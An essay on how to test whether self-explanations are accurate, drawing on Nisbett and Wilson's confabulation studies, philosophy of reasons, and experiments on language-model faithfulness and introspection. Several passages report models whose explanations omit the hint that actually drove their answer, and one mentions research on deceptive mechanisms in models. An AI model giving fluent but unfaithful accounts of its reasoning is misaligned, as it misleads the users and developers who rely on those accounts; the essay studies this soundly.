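# Establishing Ground Truth for Self-Explanations in Humans and Language Models

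## Self-explanations and what would make one accurate

A self-explanation is a statement by a person or a language model about why it gave an answer or made a choice. Social scientists rely on self-explanations when they ask people why they like a candidate or moved house. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce them when users ask them to justify a reply, and developers use these explanations to debug the models. Psychologists have known for decades that people sometimes confabulate, meaning they give a sincere but false account of their own reasons. Language models can also produce a fluent account that leaves out what influenced the answer.

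Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may have examined his enjoyment and found its source. But he could give the same explanation after asking himself why people in general enjoy parties, settling on the obvious answer, and checking only that his worst enemies weren't there.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a one-sentence hint, or cue, that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. Across three models, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22 percent. When the models had to explain their choices, three of the four models in the study credited the expert in 1.8 percent of items or fewer, and the fourth did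 so in 6.4 percent.

Ground truth is evidence about the real causes of an answer, obtained independently of the explanation being tested. To know that the guest's account is true, we would need to know whether he would have enjoyed the evening less in other company, but the party can't be repeated to find out. If a model picks option C and cites a clue in the question, we would need to know what it would have picked without the clue, and what it would have picked without the expert. Eftekharizadeh could measure the expert's effect because each model answered each question twice, once with the expert cue and once without it.

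### Plausibility, accuracy and inside knowledge

People often conflate three separate questions about an explanation: whether it is convincing, whether it is true, and whether the speaker had inside knowledge of its truth. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind a model's output. For people's explanations, the ordinary word "accurate" means the same thing as "faithful".

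Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because a reader who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that explains its outputs by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would distrust outputs explained by punctuation, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached any of its outputs. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind for a judge weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

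Language models may do better on plausibility than on faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses people prefer, may work against faithful explanation. People can reward only what convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies the process it describes and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input where it doesn't match the process. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

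An explanation can be accurate without coming from self-knowledge. If the guest really did enjoy the party because of the people, his explanation is accurate, but a stranger who knew only that he went to a party could have guessed the same thing. By contrast, a hungry person has a way of knowing about their hunger that a bystander lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to introduce what philosophers call privileged access.

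The observer baseline, which is the accuracy an outsider reaches when guessing the causes from the same visible evidence, makes this difference measurable. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers given a general description of the situation. They drew on an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details, including the applicant's academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then reported how each detail had affected their rating of her intelligence, and their reports correlated 0.94 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The guesses of observers who had only a summary of each detail correlated 0.98 with the same effects.

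So the readers were right, but common sense was enough to explain their accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson took such results to mean that people explain themselves mostly from shared theories of cause and effect. But when outsiders already score 0.98, even a speaker with perfect inside knowledge can barely outscore them, so a tie on an easy question is only weak evidence that the speaker lacks such knowledge.

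### Causes, and why there is no answer key

Testing whether a self-explanation is accurate requires a definition of cause. The most useful definition here is counterfactual. A cause is a factor without which the answer would have been different, other things equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume in 1748 and its modern form to David Lewis in 1973. In Lewis's version, for two distinct events *c* and *e* that both happened, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have happened without *c*. "Other things equal" means holding the past fixed up to about the moment *c* happened. The test for the expert cue therefore deletes one sentence and keeps the question, the options and the model the same.

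Chance complicates this. Suppose someone wires a bomb to a Geiger counter and turns up a dial that makes an explosion more likely, and the bomb goes off. Turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. For such cases, Lewis loosened the condition to require only that the chance of *e* would have been much lower without *c*. People and language models both vary in their answers to the same question, so the looser condition often applies. The simple test can also miss a real cause when a second one would have produced the same answer without it.

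Either way, the definition refers to a course of events that never took place. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stated the difficulty exactly. Take a unit *u*, which may be a person or a piece of equipment, and two conditions, a treatment *t* and a control *c*. Write Y(u, t) for the response the unit would give under treatment and Y(u, c) for its response under control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference

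Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

and one of the two terms is always missing, because the unit went through only one of the conditions. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. It is also the reason that no self-explanation comes with an answer key: the key would have to list what the speaker would have answered in circumstances that never arose.

Holland described two ways round the problem. One is to assume that the unit stays the same between trials. A person who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on concludes that the switch did it, which is sound so long as the lamp had not been flickering on its own. The other is to give up on the single unit and estimate an average, exposing some units to the treatment and others to the control:

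T = average of Y(u, t) − average of Y(u, c)

Each route rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test. Research on people mostly takes the second route, since someone who has answered a question once may remember it when asked again. A language model is much closer to the light switch, because an experimenter can restart the same model from the same state, with no memory of the first attempt, and change one thing in the input.

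Each model needs its own ground truth. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, with the options "to be helpful" and "to take credit". If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", a model may switch from the first option to the second. If it does, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. Another model might not react to the word, and for that model the same explanation would be false. Explanations written by people cannot serve as the ground truth, because they would record what people think a model should have used.

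### How a language model answers, and then explains

The text that a language model receives is called a prompt. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then runs a forward pass, a single calculation through a stack of layers that takes in the tokens so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. This calculation uses the model's weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. It also produces activations, which are intermediate results that change with every prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer therefore cannot look up the reason for an answer in the model's design.

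After each forward pass, a separate step picks the next token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

When a user then asks why the model chose option C, the model generates its explanation through further forward passes over a longer text that contains the question, the answer and the new request. Eftekharizadeh writes that nothing guarantees these passes involve whatever drove the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a self-explanation comes from the same process as any other prediction, without access to information about that process. That conclusion seems premature,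 because in most current models the later passes can draw on the activations computed for the earlier tokens, which carry traces of the first calculation. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model uses these traces, since the transcript alone cannot show it. If an explanation never mentions the expert, the model may have ignored the cue or used it without saying so.

The observer baseline can also be applied to models, with another model or a simple statistical classifier as the observer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare a weak test of introspection to praising a feverish patient's self-knowledge when he correctly reads a thermometer. They require a model to learn about its own state more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, four models wrote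 a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then judged whether their own temperature setting was high or low. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Their judgements were no better than chance, and no better than those of other models shown the same prompt and sentence. However, temperature is hard for a model to detect because it is applied after the forward pass, so it can affect the activations only through the words the model has already produced.

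Other comparisons favour the models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked other models to predict how the first would judge a similar patient, for example one who differed only in age. Reading the first model's explanation cut the predictors' error rate by 11 to 37 percent. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Still, 5 to 15 percent of the self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, so a model's self-explanations can be more useful than an outsider's and still be badly wrong in a good many cases. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports an advantage for self-explanation, after special training.

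*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) identifies a weakness in such comparisons. A model may predict itself better than it predicts another model only because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies. The result also depends on the choice of outsider. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models had apparently learned to report on their own activations, and found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well. They add that even if the reports did depend on activations, this would not amount to introspection, since everything a model does depends on its activations, including judging whether a film review is favourable. The results on privileged access are mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says.

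How far an investigator can pursue these questions depends on their access to the model. Black-box access shows only the model's input and output text, which is what an ordinary chatbot user sees. White-box access lets an investigator read and change the model's weights and activations. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public. Singh and colleagues could not repeat an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on the original Claude models because outsiders cannot access those models' internals, so they used four open-weight models instead.

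### The order of work

The first step in checking a self-explanation is to specify what it claims. "I chose C because it fits the second clue" could mean that the clue led the model to choose C, or only that the clue supports C, which might be true however the model reached its answer. An investigator who doesn't specify the claim before seeing the results can reconcile almost any result with the explanation. For this reason, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be independent and able to refute the explanation.

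The investigator then manipulates the suspected cause, say by deleting the expert or rewriting the clue, and compares the answers with and without it. If the dispute is about inside knowledge, the comparison should also include the observer baseline. With white-box access, the next step is to examine the model's internals, for instance by activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Finding information about the cue in the activations is not enough, since a model can hold information that does not affect its explanation.

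Judgement should come last and claim no more than the tests support. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that measures of faithfulness are proxies resting on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Eftekharizadeh's rule for internal evidence deliberately treats positive and negative results differently. A positive result counts only if it exceeds the result of a matched control, which is a similar intervention that carries no information about the cue. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because the explanation may have drawn on the cue by a route that nobody tested.

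## Deciding what an explanation claims

Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings, and heard explanations much like "I chose it because it was better made." A shopper who says this about a coat could mean at least three things. She could be justifying her choice by saying that good workmanship is a reason to buy the coat. She could be reporting the consideration she acted on, which is what she saw as counting in the coat's favour. Or she could be making a causal claim, that she would have bought a different coat if the workmanship had seemed no better than that of the others.

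Anyone can check the justification by looking at the seams, without consulting the buyer. The causal claim is about the buyer, and researchers could refute it by altering the seams and observing what she picks. Philosophers disagree about whether an experiment could also refute her report of the consideration she acted on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction between reasons, with the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it. But the government may have acted partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Those shareholdings don't change how good the case for the tax is, so a minister can defend it well without telling voters why it passed.

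The entry's other example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. The consideration he acts on is her supposed infidelity, but she was faithful, so the killing is explained by his false belief, without which he would not have killed her. A causal claim should therefore refer to what the speaker took to be true. A buyer who misjudges the coat's stitching may still have bought it because of that misjudgement.

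### Anscombe's "Why?" and Davidson's "because"

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a special sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. In the extracts in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man asked why he knocked a cup off the table may answer that he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. Another man, asked why he killed someone, may answer, "He killed my father." Both answers mention something that happened earlier, but only the second gives a reason for acting.

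The question of why a person did something does not apply if he did not know he was doing it. Anscombe pointed out that one action has many descriptions. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, and then it makes no sense to ask for his reason for sawing Smith's plank.

Anscombe also held that "a motive is not a cause at all". A mental cause, in her usage, is what someone would mention if asked what produced the action, such as a sight, a sound or a passing thought. A motive interprets the action by showing how the person saw it. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Keshav Singh draws the consequence that if only the agent's own understanding settles what her reason was, a hidden mental cause is irrelevant, however good the evidence for it. Singh expects many readers to find this harder to accept than the rest of Anscombe's view.

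Anscombe's view still allows some checks. She held that a person who claims to do one thing in order to bring about another must treat the admission "but if I do this, that won't happen" as incompatible with that intention. Suppose a buyer says she chose a coat in order to have one that would last, then concedes she knew it would fall apart by spring. Her admission contradicts her explanation, so the explanation can be rejected without an experiment.

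According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Donald Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus with his essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", published that year and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). He took a reason to combine an attitude in favour of some kind of action, such as wanting or feeling obliged, with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it.

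Davidson agreed that such a pair makes an action intelligible by showing what the person saw in it. But he argued that this is not enough to explain the action, because someone can have a good reason for an action and yet do it for a different reason. For example, a driver approaching a turn may know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, but raise his arm to wave to a friend. Davidson argued that to say the driver raised his arm *because* he wanted to signal is to say that this reason caused him to raise it.

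In another of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Both motives fit the act equally well, and Davidson thought the poisoner could be wrong about which one made him do it. If so, a report of the reason someone acted on contains a causal claim, and evidence about causes can refute it.

Davidson also answered an objection that bears on how to test such reports. Critics said that causes involve general laws, whereas a man who gives in to a threat today may defy the same threat tomorrow. Davidson replied that he could be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. So a buyer who says she chose a coat because of its workmanship is not claiming that she always chooses that way, and she is not proved wrong if she later buys one for its colour.

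### What the later replies change

Davidson offered causation as the best available account of that "because", so a rival account could challenge his argument. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* illustrates the rival accounts with the case of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. For Davidson, meeting Carol is Amelie's reason because her wish to see Carol caused the trip. Carl Ginet says instead that Amelie travels with the intention of meeting Carol, and that this intention need not cause the trip. George Wilson and Scott Sehon explain the trip by its purpose, which they do not analyse in terms of causes.

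*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* makes a different objection to Davidson's argument. To explain why Amelie acts on one reason rather than the other, a follower of Davidson must add that it was the stronger motive, and Davidson's opponents can say that too. *Why reasons may not be causes* argues that Davidson wanted a more determinate link between reason and action than such explanations need to provide. Capraru grants that these replies weaken Davidson's original argument, but reasonably asks why people so regularly do what they have reason to do if their reasons have no causal power. He finds the answers so far unsatisfactory.

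Davidson himself raised a well-known difficulty for his view. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he does not let go for that reason. Davidson said the causal connection was of the wrong sort. Anscombe replied that any causal connection one could identify would be "wrong", because it would always leave open whether the person acted for the sake of the end.

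The dispute matters less for checking explanations than its length suggests. Wilson accepts that people generally would not act as they do without their reasons, and treats this as a basic fact about agency. Both camps could therefore agree on what happens when Carol cancels and Steve does not. If Amelie stays at home, the trip depended on Carol. If she goes anyway, a follower of Davidson will suspect that she was wrong about her reason, unless seeing Steve was a backup reason. A follower of Anscombe can accept the same result and still say that she was going to see Carol. The experiment tests the causal claim, but what the result shows about her reason depends on a philosophical view that the experiment does not test.

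Glock thinks the real conflict is over whether reasons are states of believing and desiring, as Davidson officially held, or the facts that people believe and the things they desire. An investigator can often proceed without settling this question either. For example, if Carol calls to cancel, both the fact and Amelie's belief about it change.

### Why this one, and why now

Davidson noticed that one could also ask why the driver raised his arm *when* he did. The answer is that he had just seen his turn coming up. His wish to arrive safely cannot explain the timing, because he had it for the whole journey, but seeing the turn would not have made him raise his arm if he had no need to signal. The trigger and the reason can both be genuine, and Davidson compared such cases to a bridge that collapses because of a structural defect. The defect is a real cause even if nobody knows which event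 finally brought the bridge down, and finding that event would not make the defect any less real.

Most "why" questions are implicitly about why one thing happened rather than another. Suppose Amelie travels to Chicago to meet Carol, and goes on Friday because the fare is cheap that day. If one friend says she went because of Carol and another says she went because of the fare, both are right. Carol explains why she went to Chicago rather than staying at home, and the fare explains why she went on Friday rather than Monday. If the Friday fare had been higher, she would have gone on Monday, but if the meeting had been cancelled, she wouldn't have gone at all. The friends would disagree only if they gave incompatible explanations of the same contrast. People can also seem to disagree when they describe the same process at different levels of detail, such as when one cites a belief and another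 cites brain activity.

The same thing can happen with a language model. Suppose that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, but an expert's endorsement has caused the model to choose C. The model's explanation is that the passage rules out D. This may correctly explain why it chose C rather than D, but it doesn't explain why it chose C rather than B, which is what the experimenter wanted to know.

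### Whether a model has reasons at all

Philosophers disagree about what makes a consideration someone's reason, and in the case of language models they also disagree about whether the model is an agent that can have reasons at all. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that it is not. He describes a model's operation as a mapping, learned from data, from inputs to the probabilities of outputs, and argues that these outputs are neither guided by reasons nor owned by the model as commitments. Random variation between answers, in his view, does not amount to choice either. Keshet rejects several ways of resisting this conclusion, including the intentional stance, the policy of attributing beliefs and aims to any system whose behaviour they help to predict.

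*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) discusses much weaker models and takes a more favourable, though guarded, view. A model trained only on text can infer the likely beliefs and goals of whoever wrote a passage. Andreas argued that the model's representations of these can influence what it writes next the way a speaker's intentions influence speech. He called such models building blocks for systems that act intentionally, but did not say that they already act intentionally themselves. His view and Keshet's conflict less than they appear to, because Andreas describes what certain representations do, whereas Keshet asks what it would take to be responsible for an answer.

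*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) borrows Davidson's distinction directly. It defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and requires causal evidence that the objective organises the behaviour. The definition requires neither humanlike consciousness nor a theory of free will. The paper finds that none of its experimental designs can show that a deceptive objective arose within a model, because signals supplied from outside could explain the behaviour. It identifies no other experiment that resolves the problem.

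An investigator can test a causal claim without settling this debate, just as someone can find out whether an open window turns on the heating without deciding whether the thermostat has reasons. Even on Keshet's account, a model maps inputs to outputs, so changing an input can show what affects the output. The debate does matter for the consideration reading. If Keshet is right, a model's statement "I weighed her experience and chose her for it" cannot be true on that reading, though her experience may well have caused the answer.

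### One hiring decision, rewritten

Suppose a manager at a charity is choosing between two finalists for an accountant job. Amara has six years of audit experience and Ben has two. Amara also has another offer that expires on Friday, and her file is on top. The manager picks Amara on Friday. A language model that receives the same job description and files, in the same order, also picks her. Both explain, "I chose Amara because she was the stronger candidate."

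The first step is to specify which contrast the explanation addresses. If a colleague objects that the manager really acted because of Friday's deadline, he may be explaining why she decided that day rather than the following week, but the claim to check is about why she chose Amara rather than Ben.

The investigator then has to replace "stronger" with something that can be altered in a test. Asked what "stronger" meant, the manager and the model both cite audit experience. If they could name nothing, the explanation would be too vague to be shown false. The investigator records their answer before running any test, because the model might cite something else if asked again. The vague sentence now becomes three separate claims.

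| Reading | Rewritten claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Amara's extra audit experience makes her better suited to this job than Ben. | Facts about the job or the applicants, for example that the post involves no auditing. |
| Consideration acted on | The chooser took Amara's experience to count in her favour and chose her in that light. | For the manager, her notes or her answers under questioning; Anscombe and Davidson differ on whether causal evidence counts. For the model, there is no agreed test. |
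| Causal claim | With two years of experience in Amara's file and all else equal, the chooser would have been much less likely to pick her. | The chooser picks Amara about as often after the change. |

The investigator should define "much less likely" as a number, such as a drop of at least 20 percentage points, before seeing any results. The edit should also keep the file consistent. If the stated experience is changed to "two years" but the file still lists six years of auditing jobs, the test has introduced a contradiction as well as removing experience.

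The manager has already read the files, so evidence about her causal claim must come from other managers or from her other decisions. The model can be rerun with no memory of the files. If it picks Amara in 90 of 100 runs with the original file and in 88 of 100 with the edited one, the causal claim has failed, though Amara may still be the better accountant. If it picks her in only 30 of 100 runs with the edited file, the causal claim has passed this test. But that result would not show that the model acted on a reason in Keshet's sense, or that experience was the only thing that mattered.

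The order of the files might also have mattered. Suppose that putting Ben's file on top cuts Amara's share from 90 runs to 60. Amara's experience could still have made a difference, since both factors can be causes. But the result would contradict the claim that the order made no difference, so an investigator who wants to test that claim has to record it separately. If someone asks the manager why she chose the top file, she can fairly reply that she didn't know she was doing so, and on Anscombe's account the question then has no application. But if she insists that the order had no effect on her, she is making a causal claim that could be wrong.

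## Testing people's explanations with group experiments

Since the hiring manager can't judge the two files afresh, researchers can test whether a detail in Amara's file matters by giving the original to one group of managers and an altered version to another. If they assign managers at random, the groups should be alike on average, and a clear difference in how often they choose Amara is evidence that the altered detail had an effect. The researchers then ask the managers whether that detail affected them and compare the answers with the measured effect. Managers can be wrong by denying an influence the researchers found or by reporting one they didn't find.

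Some of the evidence Nisbett and Wilson reviewed came from experiments of this kind that used deception. In 1966 Nisbett and Schachter gave people a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some of them beforehand that a pill, actually a placebo, would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are the usual symptoms of being shocked. The researchers expected these subjects to tolerate more because they would blame the pill for their symptoms. These subjects took four times as much current as the others, but only 3 of the 12 said they had connected their symptoms with the pill. A typical subject suggested that he might have got used to shocks by building radios as a boy. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, subjects tended to say that many people probably would react that way, but that they hadn't.

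The comparison shows that the story about the pill made a difference, but not that the subjects reasoned as the researchers supposed. Those who denied blaming the pill may have been right about that, but they missed that the story had affected them at all. Nisbett and Wilson then ran a series of small studies of ordinary judgements, mostly without deception. They chose situations in which subjects plainly noticed both the factor and their own response, and had little pride at stake.

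### The stockings

In the best known of these studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied it when asked directly whether position could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments.

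A companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people chose the right-most item far more often than chance would predict. This makes a fluke less likely, though the study is not an independent replication. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), cite later research by Dayan and Bar-Hillel on how a dish's position on a menu influences what diners order, which supports the claim that position can affect a choice. A full replication would also have to ask people why they chose an item and whether its position affected their choice.

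Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers might have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. A shopper who suspected that she had just taken the last pair might not tell an interviewer who had asked her about quality. The study doesn't show whether the shoppers were unaware of the effect or too embarrassed to report it.

Newell and Shanks raise a different objection, which they credit to a 1978 reply by Smith and Miller. They accept that people preferred the right-most pair but deny that its position was the immediate cause. The shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair unless it was worse. Since all the pairs were identical, she would always choose the last one. Position would matter only because it set the order of inspection, and the shopper could truthfully say that she was judging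 quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing flats from Monday to Thursday and taking Thursday's. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

This objection doesn't make the shoppers' denials true. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to critics, Shanks and Newell themselves adopt the counterfactual view of causes. On that view, position is a cause if the shopper would not have chosen the same pair at the other end of the table, even if position affects the choice only through the order of inspection. The proposed rule also doesn't support a shopper who says that her pair was better made, because it selects the last pair when the pairs seem equally good. She would have rejected a torn pair because of its quality, but she took the last pair rather than the first because of the order.

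The objection does undermine the inference from a false denial to an unconscious decision. A shopper may know how she decided without realising that this way of deciding favours the right-hand end. Newell and Shanks say that to show the process itself was unconscious, researchers would need to find that shoppers deny comparing each pair with the previous one, and Nisbett and Wilson did not ask about that. An experimenter could also have half the shoppers start from the right. If the order of inspection matters, those shoppers should choose the left-most pair most often, but if location matters, they should still favour the right-most pair.

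*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics are wrong to use the stocking study against introspection. It holds that introspection is about the decision process itself, such as comparing the pairs and settling on one, and not about what caused that process to go as it did. It adds that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or looking back on what one did. If so, a shopper who works out a wrong answer afterwards has reasoned badly, and her error is little evidence about whether she could observe her decision while making it. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't defend the shopper's explanation, because "position made no difference" is a claim about causes, however she arrived at it.

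One philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks's article argued that the stockings were a poor test of introspection because the pairs were identical. No shopper had a good reason to report for her choice, so almost any answer she gave was bound to be wrong. The commentator compared this to testing colour vision in the dark. The objection is strong against the stockings but weaker against the nightgowns, which did differ and still showed the position effect.

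### The disliked teacher

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies avoids some of these difficulties because it tested a factor that people normally care about. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him answer questions pleasantly and enthusiastically, while the other half saw him act as a rigid disciplinarian who distrusted his students. The students then rated how much they liked him and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

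Most students who saw the warm version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as attractive, and most who saw the cold version rated all three as irritating. Yet students in both groups firmly denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed instead that the three attributes had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that these students had reversed cause and effect.

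The experiment supports only half of that conclusion. It varied the teacher's warmth but not his accent, so his warmth must have affected how students rated the accent. A student who denied any such influence was probably wrong. The unchanged accent can't explain why one group liked him less than the other, but it might have made both groups like him less, in which case the students who blamed it were partly right. Testing those students' claim would have required another version of the interview with the same behaviour and a different accent. We also can't be sure that his mannerisms stayed the same, because a man playing a martinet may not move quite as he does when he is being friendly.

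### Credit for things that made no difference

To test for the opposite error, Nisbett and Wilson asked 152 students to read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby in the bath. Some read the full extract, while others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a description of the baby, or without either. All rated its emotional impact. Removing the passages made no detectable difference, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. But 86 percent of those who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had an effect, and far more of them thought it had increased the impact than reduced it.

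Failing to detect an effect is weaker evidence than detecting one. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and half the students read each passage, the result would be consistent with a true effect of about a third of a point. A student who said the crib passage had increased the impact would be right even if the increase were that small, because she didn't say how large it was. The study is better evidence that readers overestimated the passages' effect than that the passages had no effect.

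Two other studies had the same structure. In one, 90 students watched a short documentary about poor Jewish people in large cities, some with a power saw running in the corridor and some with the projector out of focus. Neither disturbance had a detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 percent of those who had heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27 percent said this about the poor focus, and Nisbett and Wilson describe this as the one case where students' reports were reasonably accurate. In the other study, 75 students read a plan for an experiment and predicted how much electric shock they would accept. Some plans included a reassurance that the shocks would do no permanent damage. It made no difference to the predictions, but most of those who had read it said that it had.

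Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argued that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not withstand an analysis of demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that suggest to subjects what the experimenter expects. In the film study, the experimenter apologised for the noise before asking whether it had affected the ratings, and a polite student could easily take the apology as a hint that the noise should have mattered. Showing readers a single passage and asking what it contributed to the story may also prompt them to say it contributed something. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that such expectations could have contributed to these results. The same pressure can't explain why shoppers denied that position had an effect when the interviewer had just suggested it did.

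Norman Maier's two-cord problem, from 1931, gives stronger evidence that people credit the wrong cause. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of objects and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People quickly found several solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension lead, but Maier kept asking for another. Most could not work out on their own that they could tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. After several minutes, Maier would wander past and casually set a cord in motion. The subject typically had the answer within 45 seconds.

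Maier then asked the subjects how they had come up with the idea. Many said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor reported thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord and how they had used it, and only after persistent questioning.

Even these correct reports may not have come from observing the process. Maier had found that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help people solve the problem. He showed some subjects this hint before giving them the real one. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped, and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. The twirling weight looks more like the solution than the swinging cord does, since it already includes a weight, so someone guessing at the cause would be likely to pick it. This is better evidence of guesswork than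 the Updike study, because subjects reported a false cause when a real one was available to report. Nisbett and Wilson cautioned that it involves a single type of problem, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

### Comparing insiders with outsiders

If people guess at the causes of their own responses, outsiders who hear a description of the situation should make much the same guesses. Nisbett and Wilson found this repeatedly. For example, students who had read the Updike extract without the two passages predicted that including them would increase its impact. Their predictions followed almost the same pattern as the reports of students who had read the passages and wrongly said they increased the impact.

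Subjects' explanations also resembled outsiders' predictions in Latané and Darley's experiments on helping strangers. The more people who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one of them was to help. Latané and Darley asked their subjects in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the subjects persistently said no. People who only heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference to themselves or to anyone else. The subjects had an obvious motive for denial, since few people would want to admit that they had left a sick person alone because somebody else might help. But that motive is much weaker for people predicting what strangers would do.

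In Nisbett and Bellows's study of the job applicant, readers and observers both explained the intelligence ratings almost perfectly, but they were much less accurate about the other judgements. The readers' reports correlated with the measured effects of the five details at −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be with clients, and 0.11 for how flexible she would be with them. The observers were about as inaccurate. Yet the readers' and observers' reports agreed closely, correlating at 0.89 for liking, 0.84 for sympathy and 0.77 for flexibility.

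These figures are uncertain because each correlation compares averages for only five details. With five points, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 or below about -0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A correlation of 0.14 could therefore come from subjects who were generally quite good at explaining such judgements, or very bad at it. Smith and Miller argued that several of the studies, including this one, used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed this study's data and reported clear evidence that the subjects did have access to their mental processes. Because the analysis is disputed and the number of details is small, the study can't settle whether people know more about their own judgements than outsiders do.

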